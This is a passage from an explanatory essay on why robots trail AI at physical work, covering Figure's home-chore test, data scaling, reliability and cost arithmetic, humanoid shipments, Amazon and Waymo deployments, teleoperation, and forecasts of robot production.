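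Part of this difficulty may shrink as models grow. Physical Intelligence added video of people to its robot model's training data and treated the positions of their hands as if they were robot movements. When the model had first been trained on little robot data, it represented the human and robot recordings quite differently and couldn't connect them. After training on more, and more varied, robot data, it represented them similarly and learned from the human video. This suggests that video can supplement robot data but not replace it.

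Robots at work could supply data at no extra cost, but they first have to be good enough for someone to buy. Most factory robots are little help, because they repeat one movement all day and their owners save few of the recordings. Goldberg recommends starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task and the place don't. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sells parcel-sorting machines that collected 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people step in to help.

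To make such robots good enough to sell, Goldberg would combine learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometry and explicit planning of each movement. He accepts that learning from data will win in the end but doubts that it will happen soon. Roboticists disagree about how far data alone can go. Six of them held a formal debate on the question at a 2025 conference in Atlanta, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the debate as a sign that the field is divided.

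### Figure's test in 30 homes

Through an app called Index, Figure pays members of the public to film themselves doing chores and jobs. *Introducing Index* reports 16 million uploaded videos, 44,000 weekly users and $15 million in payments after four months. Figure then trained a robot model, Helix 2.5, on these recordings. Most vision-language-action models begin with a network that has already learned from text and images, but Figure started this one from random numbers.

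The 56% success rate that Figure announced in September 2026 comes from a test of Helix 2.5. According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training recordings for the three chores. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Towels had to be folded and in a basket, and a bed passed only if the pillows and duvet were flat and in the right place. Partial success earned no credit, and a trial counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety.

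The robots passed 237 of 420 trials in a blind evaluation, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure also tested a second model with the same design and training on the three chores, but without the Index recordings, and it passed 9% of trials. Since nothing else differed, the recordings must account for the improvement.

Figure called the result "zero-shot", meaning success without specific training, but the term applies only to the homes and objects. Figure had already trained its robots on tidying, folding and bed-making in other places. Each of these chores made up at most 1.9% of the Index recordings, so the model had not trained mainly on them. Still, the test doesn't show how well the robots would do chores that Figure didn't train for.

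Figure's test also needs some caution, because the company chose the chores, the homes and the pass marks, and all the homes were in one region. The 47-point difference compares Index only with a model that began from random numbers and scored 9%. The charger test suggests that a model first trained on text and images, or on robot data, would have scored higher, which would have made the difference smaller.

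Figure's videos show both progress and its limits. According to Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a robot that missed its first grasp tried again from another angle, the kind of recovery that stops errors from compounding. Another took more than five minutes to fold four towels. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some competitors say Figure's model doesn't really generalise.

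### Does more data reliably make better robots?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the amount of data, computation or parameters behind it. Such laws gave language-model developers the confidence to spend heavily, because they could predict a large model's error before training it. Figure says it has found a scaling law for robots that learn from people. It trained four models of the same size on increasing amounts of the Index recordings, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling of the data reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. Figure used the models trained on less data to forecast the error of the one trained on the most, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change in error over the range, according to Tencent Tech.

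An eightfold range is only three doublings, and the trend might not continue. A greater problem is that the law describes how well a model predicts movements, not how often it finishes the chores householders care about. Xu and colleagues found that prediction errors did not reliably track success, so they counted successes instead. Yu and colleagues' smallest and largest models had similar errors on recorded movements, yet one plugged in the charger 4 times out of 10 and the other did so 9 times. Figure's law could therefore hold exactly while the success rate stalls or jumps.

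### An hour of doing and an hour of reading

Figure's rate of collection makes the 100,000-year gap look much smaller. Tencent Tech reports that Index gathers about 35 minutes of new recordings every second. At that rate, it gathers 2,100 years of recordings per year and would reach 100,000 years in about 48 years. Figure also says it is on course to collect 100 times as much, which would cut the wait to about six months.

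These are uploads, counted before Figure removes poor footage, fraud and near-duplicates, so the useful total grows more slowly. An hour of this footage also contains less new information than an hour of reading. Goldberg's 100,000 years are mostly reading time, and a person reads about 15,000 words in an hour, with little repetition. An hour of folding towels repeats the same few movements, and each frame of video is almost identical to the last. The Substack essay therefore counts only one useful token per frame, although an image contains hundreds. Text is also exactly what a language model has to produce, while film of a human hand does not record the forces and commands that a robot needs.

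A robot may need far less than 100,000 years of recordings, however. It can start from a network that has already learned from text and pictures what a charger is and where it goes, as Yu and colleagues' model did. Narrow jobs need far less data still, and Ambi's machines began sorting parcels before they had collected most of their 22 years of data. Nobody has yet measured how many hours of human video teach a robot as much as one hour of teleoperation, or how many hours of either it would need before it could do a plumber's job.

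## Why does a robot that can do a task not yet replace the worker who does it?

A robot that packs boxes perfectly in a demonstration may still not be worth buying if it needs somebody beside it all day, or if each box costs more to pack than when a person did it. Reliability, hardware, safety rules and running costs all add to the deployment lag.

### How a 1% error rate adds up over a shift

Packing an online order might take a robot twenty steps, such as finding the item, gripping it, scanning it and closing the box. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the order, the robot packs about 82% of orders correctly (0.99²⁰). To get 99% of orders right, it has to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time, which is one error in 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

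Suppose the robot takes two minutes per order, twice as long as a person, and somebody needs three minutes to fix each failure. In an eight-hour shift the robot attempts 240 orders.

| Success at each step | Orders packed correctly | Failed orders per shift | Staff time spent on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 44 | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 5 | 14 minutes |
| 99.95% | 99% | 2 or 3 | 7 minutes |
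| 99.99% | 99.8% | 1 every two shifts | under 2 minutes |

A person could pack those 240 orders in four hours. In the first row, staff spend more than two hours on the robot's mistakes, so the robot saves less than two hours of work per shift.

The table assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never corrects itself. Robots that recover from their errors do better. Real errors also come in clusters. When a supplier changes its packaging, for example, the robot may fail on every box until someone steps in.

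Some figures are available from Chinese factories, although they come from the robots' makers. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from Aitu, a sewing-equipment maker, separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, according to the company, for one type of product and one type of cloth. At that rate, a robot that did this every 30 seconds would fail about 29 times in an eight-hour shift, or once every 17 minutes. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots can perform single processes well but can't run a whole production flow without people.

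Another robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a large electronics manufacturer. A single perfect shift can't establish very high reliability. A robot that fails at 0.13% of its tasks, or about three times per shift on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 2,283 without an error (0.9987²²⁸³ ≈ 0.05).

### Hands, batteries and wear

Blake (2026) points out in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* that the human hand has 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and thousands of touch sensors. Robot hands still often fail to open unfamiliar packaging or pick up fragile things, partly because it is hard to judge how much force to use. Lou compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms if you press too hard and slips away if you press too lightly.

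Robot hands also wear out. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, calls the hand the main hardware problem for Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. Its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, and they don't heal as skin does. Musk also wants to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month, and Tesla's engineers still have concerns about its custom gears (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Making one hand that can hold an egg is much easier than making 100,000 that keep working, according to a Chinese commentary on Tesla's delays (尝鲜派, 2026, *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？*). Nearly all of the parts are new, so Tesla can't simply order them from established suppliers.

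Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, by Blake's figures, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. The owner can swap batteries, buy spare robots or leave the machines idle. A robot arm bolted to the floor avoids the problem because it runs on mains power.

A robot's speed varies with the task. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the humanoids that move car parts from containers to trolleys are "still slower than humans", a BMW logistics manager told the New York Times (reported in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). But on a Chinese line that makes seat-belt components, a G2 robot cut the time needed to tap a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, or up to 40% more holes per hour. Tapping a hole takes the same movement every time, whereas the parts in a container can lie at any angle.

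### Working near people

Factories have traditionally put fast robots behind fences. But a robot that takes over one job in a warehouse or on an assembly line usually has to share space with the people who do the other jobs, so its owner has to limit the harm it can cause.

International safety standards for industrial robots allow two main approaches. The robot can move so gently that a collision wouldn't injure anyone, or it can track the people around it and stop before they come within reach. The second approach takes up a lot of room. The standards use a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, so if the robot needs half a second to detect someone and stop, that person covers 0.8 metres before it does. The gap must also allow for the robot's own movement and for errors in its sensors. In a narrow aisle, the robot would be stopped for much of the day.

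A robot takes longer to do a task when it moves gently. The energy in a collision rises with the square of speed, so a robot arm moving half as fast hits with a quarter of the energy but takes twice as long to do the work.

Humanoids are also harder to shut down safely. Cutting the power usually makes an arm on a fixed base safe, but a two-legged robot falls over, perhaps onto a person. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting separate rules for robots that must balance to stay upright. Meanwhile, Xinhua reports that in China the lack of common safety standards and interfaces makes each installation more expensive.

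### What an hour of robot work costs

A rough calculation shows how speed, supervision and price interact. Every input is illustrative. A robot costs $60,000 and works 4,000 hours a year, about two shifts a day on weekdays, for three years. That comes to 12,000 hours, or $5 an hour. One supervisor, who costs $30 an hour, looks after five robots, which adds $6. The robot works at half human speed, so it needs two hours to do what a person does in one. The cost of an hour of human-equivalent work is therefore

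($5 + $6) ÷ 0.5 = $22.

If the worker also costs $30 an hour, the robot saves $8. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|
| None | $22 |
| The robot works at full human speed | $11 |
| One supervisor looks after ten robots | $16 |
| The robot costs $30,000 | $17 |
| The robot costs $150,000 | $37 |
| The robot works 2,000 hours a year | $32 |
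| The robot is free | $12 |

Doubling the robot's speed saves more than halving either its price or its supervision, because it halves the whole cost. But this calculation assumes that the robot still takes up a fifth of a supervisor's time. If a robot that works twice as fast also makes twice as many mistakes an hour, it needs twice the supervision, and the cost falls only to $17.

Supervision accounts for $12 of the $22, and it depends mostly on reliability. In the packing example, the robot takes up a fifth of a supervisor's shift, or 96 minutes, which is enough time to sort out 32 failures. A robot that fails that often packs about 87% of its orders correctly. A robot that packed 99% correctly would need only seven minutes of help, and its cost would fall to about $11 without any increase in speed. An employer therefore can't learn much about cost from a demonstration that shows only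 that a robot can do the task.

Whether a robot is cheaper than a worker also depends on local wages. If workers and supervisors both cost $10 an hour, the robot costs $14 to do what a worker does in an hour. On these inputs, the robot saves money only where labour costs more than about $17 an hour. In general, the robot's own hourly cost must be less than the wage multiplied by the difference between its speed, as a fraction of a worker's, and the fraction of a supervisor's time it needs. Here that difference is 0.5 − 0.2. If a robot works at a quarter of human speed and needs a quarter of a supervisor's time, the difference is zero, so the robot would save nothing even if it were free.

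The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity, insurance and the cost of fitting the robot into the workplace. Repairs alone could change the answer. Replacing a $5,000 pair of hands every month would add $15 to each hour the robot worked and raise the total from $22 to $52. The assumption of 4,000 hours a year may also be too high. A training centre in the Chinese city of Cixi expects about 90 hours of useful work a day from 40 robots, a little over two hours each, though its purpose is to collect data, not to make goods.

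With the original inputs, the robot saves enough to repay its price in about 20 months. Aitu estimates 18 months for its own robots. Garment workers in China earn far less than $30 an hour, so Aitu must be assuming a cheaper robot, less supervision or more speed.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Most working robots are conventional machines. Factories had five million industrial robots in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), which uses the same data.

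Even the most automated countries still employ many factory workers. South Korea leads with 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, so people outnumber robots by more than nine to one. The world average is 152, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases*. In 2025, robot makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing. The largest group, 117,000, transported goods, which mostly requires navigation and little manipulation.

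Humanoids add little to these numbers. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. More than 60% were for entertainment, research or producing training data, and another 19% were for services such as guiding visitors. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and warehousing (5%). If factories installed conventional robots at the same rate as in 2025, they added about 75 for each of those 4,000 humanoids.

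Another count, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), puts the total at about 19,100 and the industrial and commercial share at more than 70%. That total is fairly close to Counterpoint's, so the two counts differ mainly on what the robots do. The industrial and commercial category may include robots that companies rent out to perform at events, a common use in China that Counterpoint counts as entertainment. Both counts are of shipments, and a shipped robot may be working, in storage or performing at a trade fair.

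Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will account for 72% of installations in 2027. Factories and warehouses accounted for 18% in early 2026.

#### Carmakers and warehouses

BMW has one of the longest-running trials of humanoid robots. Figure reported in November 2025 that its previous model had loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at Spartanburg for about eleven months. The robot had worked more than 1,250 hours, about a third of what the cost calculation assumes for the same period, and its forearm had broken down more often than any other part. In June 2026 Figure's newer robot took over parts sequencing, putting components in the order the assembly line needs them (Boeriu, *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina*, 2026). BMW is also testing humanoids in Leipzig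 (eWeek, *BMW's Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*, 2026).

Tesla has repeatedly missed its targets. Musk predicted in January 2025 that Tesla would make 10,000 Optimus robots that year, but a year later he admitted that none was doing useful work in its factories, as 尝鲜派 recounts. By October 2026 Tesla had begun production in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate because parts of the design were still changing, and he expected to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027. In December he said large-scale production would come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Tesla plans to have the first 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to produce training data,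 so even high output might not put many robots to work.

GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, will try out Apollo humanoids from the American company Apptronik from 2027. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of them over four years, a small number compared with its more than 150,000 employees. GXO will rent the robots, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Renting should leave more of the risk with Apptronik if the robots break down or soon become obsolete.

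Some manufacturers doubt that they need humanoids. General Motors is testing robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. Car plants have already automated many of those jobs, so the jobs left for humanoids are the awkward ones. Carmakers also face opposition from workers, and Hyundai's have gone on strike over its robot plans.

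Robots don't always displace workers when they arrive. Lou says that far more garment workers retire or leave the industry each year than robots replace, and that factories can't recruit enough people to fill their jobs.

### Amazon's robots and its hiring

Amazon has more experience with robots than almost any other employer. Robotics 24/7's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model to power its robotic fleet* reports that the company has deployed its millionth robot, and that an AI model called DeepFleet coordinates the robots' routes and cuts their travel time by 10%. In June 2026 Amazon introduced a mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). But most of its robots carry shelves, carts or packages around the warehouse, and people still do much of the picking and packing.

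Amazon built Blue Jay to automate more of that work. The system, unveiled in October 2025, used coordinated robot arms to pick, stow and group items at one station, replacing three separate robotic stations. In a test at a South Carolina site, it was already handling about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores. Engineers had taken it from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems. But by 25 February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it, according to a note added to Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*. The note gives no reason for stopping, but it states that Amazon will keep using the underlying technology.

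A system like Blue Jay also leaves a quarter of item types for people to handle. The warehouse still needs staff, space and a separate process for those items, so it can't save three quarters of the labour unless those items are easy to separate from the rest.

Amazon is still trying to automate manipulation. It reportedly runs about 500 production robots on a newer model, FAR-1, and plans ten times as many in 2027. Even 5,000 robots would be about half a percent of its fleet.

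Amazon's hiring plans suggest that robots can affect jobs without replacing particular workers. In October 2025 the New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that the company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it handled. Executives hoped to avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033 while selling twice as many products. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one team.

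These figures describe jobs that Amazon would otherwise have created, so they aren't forecasts of layoffs. They are hard to check because nobody can observe how many people Amazon would have hired without the robots. People looking for work near one of its warehouses would find fewer openings, even if nobody who works there loses a job to a machine.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the longest-running example of a robot that could do a job years before it was in wide use. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of its cars, which had no steering wheel. The project became Waymo, which started a taxi service near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018 but kept staff behind the wheel for most trips. It began offering driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. By November 2025 it had about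 2,500 cars, a small fleet for a country with far more than a million taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

Waymo took about six years to demonstrate the capability and five more to open the first public driverless service. It spent much of that time on rare situations, such as road works, emergency vehicles and pedestrians who behave unpredictably. Sandesh Patnam, a technology investor, writes in Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet* that the first 90% of the capability came fairly quickly and each further step was harder and more expensive.

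Accidents also slowed the industry. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its taxi business.

Patnam thinks robots are a harder problem than self-driving cars, because a driver chooses from a few actions while a robot handling objects has countless possible movements. Cars also had a hardware advantage, because manufacturers already knew how to build a vehicle that would last for years, whereas Tesla is still working on the fingers of its Optimus robot.

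Other differences favour robots. A car has to be extremely safe before anyone can remove the driver, because a single mistake can kill. A robot that drops a parcel usually does little harm, and its owner can put it behind a fence, give it a single task and keep a person nearby, so even an imperfect robot can make money. The slow rollout of driverless taxis is therefore a better guide to robots that work among the public, such as in hospitals or homes, than to robots in warehouses.

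### Doing manual work from another country

When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it sometimes sends a request for advice to a staff member. That person answers the question or suggests a route, but the car continues to drive itself. Waymo told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of these staff work in the Philippines.

Through teleoperation, remote workers can supply the skill that a robot lacks, so physical work can move to a country with lower wages before anyone has automated it.

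On a small scale, remote workers already step in when robots fail. Rest of World, a magazine about technology outside the West, reported in 2025 that workers in Manila were monitoring robots that restock shelves in Japanese convenience stores. The robots, from the Tokyo company Telexistence, do most of the work themselves, but when one drops a can, a worker in Manila puts on a headset and picks it up remotely. One worker can monitor about 50 robots and earns a few hundred dollars a month.

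The earlier calculation shows why remote operation might interest an employer. Suppose the robot still costs $5 an hour and works at half human speed, but has no autonomy and needs a full-time operator who earns $4 an hour. An hour of human-equivalent work then costs ($5 + $4) ÷ 0.5 = $18, against $30 for a local worker. If the robot works alone most of the time and needs only a fifth of an operator, the cost falls to $11.60. These inputs are also illustrative, and the result depends heavily on speed. People usually work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands, and at a quarter of human speed the same work with a full-time operator would cost $36 an hour.

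Distance also delays a remote operator's control of a robot. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip between Manila and Los Angeles, roughly 12,000 kilometres apart, takes at least 120 milliseconds. Cameras, computers and network equipment add to the delay. The operator can still tell the robot which can to pick up, but the robot has to make the fast adjustments that keep the can from slipping. A lost connection can leave the robot stuck mid-task, and householders may not want a stranger seeing inside their homes through its cameras.

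Remotely operated robots could therefore affect cleaners and shelf stackers in rich countries before robots are skilled enough to replace them on their own. Remote operation could also shorten the capability lag, because the operators' work would give robot makers more training data.

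## How long could the delay last?

Forecasts of the delay differ mainly because forecasters disagree about what robots are missing. If robots lack only good control, better software could reach every suitable robot within days. AI may also speed up the development of that software, since researchers at the leading AI companies already leave most of their coding to it. If robots also lack good bodies, engineers have to design, test and manufacture new hands and joints, which takes years.

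In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree on this point. Cotra, who works at METR, a group that measures AI abilities, thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. Lee, a journalist who has covered delivery robots and driverless cars, thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. They were forecasting when AI systems and robots could run their own mines, power stations and chip factories, and keep growing in number, if every human died. That is much harder than building robot cleaners. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not reach that level of independence within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20.

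### If robots mainly lack good software

People who work through machines provide the best evidence that robot bodies are already good enough. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues from these cases in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. He adds that some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He concludes that an AI able to do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, could also operate robots.

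Remote control is better evidence of what robots could do than of what anyone would pay for them to do. As Binder notes, it was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. An operator who takes an hour to do a ten-minute job remotely is useful in a nuclear plant but not in a hotel.

AI could also speed up robot development. AI agents can write and test the programs that train robots, and they might build simulators that model contact more accurately or design better hands and production lines. The gain is uncertain because someone still has to build and test each design. Video of people at work may supply much of the missing data if Figure's results extend beyond its three chores.

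Cameras and a capable model could also let some of the five million industrial robots already in factories do new kinds of work. This would not require any new robot factories.

### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect the delay to end abruptly once robots can build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the think tank Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this growth in the number of robots to start after AI has automated digital work, and to be slower at first than the growth of digital AI. Companies have less data on physical tasks, and millions of robots take years to build, while a new AI model can run in millions of copies at once.

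Davidson and Hadshar describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers, watching through cameras and giving advice. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, assuming that workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles as office workers change jobs. That extra labour could help build the robot factories that come next.

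Davidson and Hadshar use two figures for American manufacturing in 2022 to estimate how fast those factories could multiply. Its buildings and equipment were worth about $5.4 trillion, and it added about $2.6 trillion of value that year. (They write "billion" instead of "trillion", but the ratio is the same.) If all of that value went into new factories, the stock of buildings and equipment would double in about two years. They estimate that it would take a year or less with round-the-clock work and better management by AI.

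Binder reached a similar figure with a more detailed method. He used the US government's 2017 record of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that an economy's output would double about once a year if machines did all the work. Today's economy can't grow that fast because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

Binder's calculation starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He thinks current systems are not close. Even after AGI arrives, he expects total output to take several years to double, because the machines that make robots would be scarce. Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, replied that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is.

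The length of the delay also depends heavily on how good the robots are. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock and replaces a person who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The slower, supervised robot in the previous section took 20 months to pay for itself, so Binder's example leaves out most of the deployment lag.

### Brooks's case for a long delay

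Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers are spending their money on the wrong kind of training. His argument in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) is largely about touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, according to Fortune (2025). Video doesn't record what they detect, and Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, summarizes Brooks as saying that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record it. If so, more video won't teach robots how people adjust their grip.

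One reply is that robots can use different senses. Driverless cars supplement their cameras with lasers and radar, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared. Robots may also need less touch than Brooks supposes. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But the company's 52% average success rate on household challenges is far below what an employer needs, so Brooks could still be right about what reliable, human-level handling requires.

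Brooks expects plenty of humanoid robots within 15 years, or by about 2040. He thinks they won't look like people or today's humanoids, so spending on current designs may not make them arrive sooner.

Physical tests also slow the improvement of robot bodies. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A programmer can fix a bug and rerun the test the same afternoon, but testing whether a new elbow will last a year may take months. AI could speed up the design of better elbows without making these tests much shorter.

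Even a robot that works can spread slowly. Lee once watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Brooks thinks making a system work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

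### Robots get cheaper more slowly than AI

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania cite a much slower fall in the cost of industrial robots, from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. That is about 5% a year. At Epoch's rate, the cost of reaching a given AI score would fall fivefold in under eight months.

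The robot figure is only a rough guide. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how robot costs fall as production grows. They list an estimate from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. The price of an arm also leaves out the cost of programming it, which better AI could reduce. Prices of newer kinds of robot have fallen much faster. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, and Denain and Rivière report that Chinese firms have undercut Boston Dynamics' four-legged robots by over 90%.

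Brooks expects the fall in robot prices to reach a limit. Chips became cheaper as engineers made their parts smaller, but a robot that lifts boxes has to remain strong enough to lift them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines may be four times as large as they need to be, which might allow their price to fall to a quarter of what it is now.

Optimists about robot prices differ less from Brooks than they seem to. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates that a humanoid costs about $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. After eight doublings, it would cost about $17,000, compared with $25,000 under Brooks's fourfold fall. If the cost halved with each doubling, as ARK estimates, it would fall to about $400, which is hard to believe for a machine full of motors and batteries.

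Cheaper machines would shorten the delay only so far, because supervision cost more than the robot itself in the previous section's calculation.

### How many robots could factories build?

Suppose a fully capable humanoid existed today. Makers shipped just over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so assume 50,000 for the whole year. If output doubled every year, it would pass 10 million a year in 2034. If each robot lasted three years, about 22 million would then be in use. Even if each did one person's job, they would replace only about 2% of one billion workers, and Denain and Rivière write that billions of people do physical work.

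The date depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Output doubles every | First year with output above 10 million | First year with a billion robots at work |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2030 | 2033 |
| Year | 2034 | 2040 |
| Two years | 2042 | 2053 |

Output of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but Denain and Rivière doubt that this will last. Output was still tiny, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of four-legged robots, a more established product, doubled every ten months. Output of robot arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years. Davidson and Hadshar find that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

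Wartime industries have grown faster. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output grew more than fourfold a year, although the industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Yearly doubling is therefore faster than most consumer booms but slower than the most urgent war production. It would have to continue for 14 years to put a billion robots to work by 2040.

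Robot makers would also need more parts and factories. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement. The world makes about three million of one type a year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so current output would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if nobody else bought any. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A factory takes at best six to nine months to build in China, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

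Denain and Rivière think that if robots became capable enough at the end of 2027 to cause a huge rise in demand, makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Both ranges are well above the 800,000 that yearly doubling would give for 2030. The estimates leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up production in later years.

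Far fewer than a billion robots would be enough to affect particular workers. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* forecast page, Rivière comments that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. If the number of humanoids worldwide doubled every year, it would pass 7 million in 2033. Employers in high-wage countries have the most to save and would probably buy first, so warehouse workers there could lose work years before robots made much difference to manual labour worldwide.

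### What forecasters expect

Few surveys separate physical from digital work, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, does. Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI by non-physical work alone, as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, expected it in 2047.

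Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect some impressive robots much sooner. In December 2026, they estimated that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032, though only 16 people had answered. In October 2025, fifty-three forecasters gave the same month for a reliable, general household robot, with a range from 2029 to 2038. The estimate for a robot that could change a nappy was July 2041.

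We can't calculate the lag by subtracting one forecast date from the other, because the two groups answered questions with very different standards. Building one small house is much easier than outperforming nine in ten builders at nearly everything they do. Subtracting the dates would seem to put house-building robots 18 years ahead of AI that masters office work, the opposite of a robot lag.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about three possible levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, they do the dishes as quickly as people, and in the rapid scenario, they can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The average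 economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 61.4% chance. But the scenarios also covered research, software and creative work, and respondents had to choose the best overall match, so an economist could have chosen the rapid scenario while doubting that robots would advance that far.

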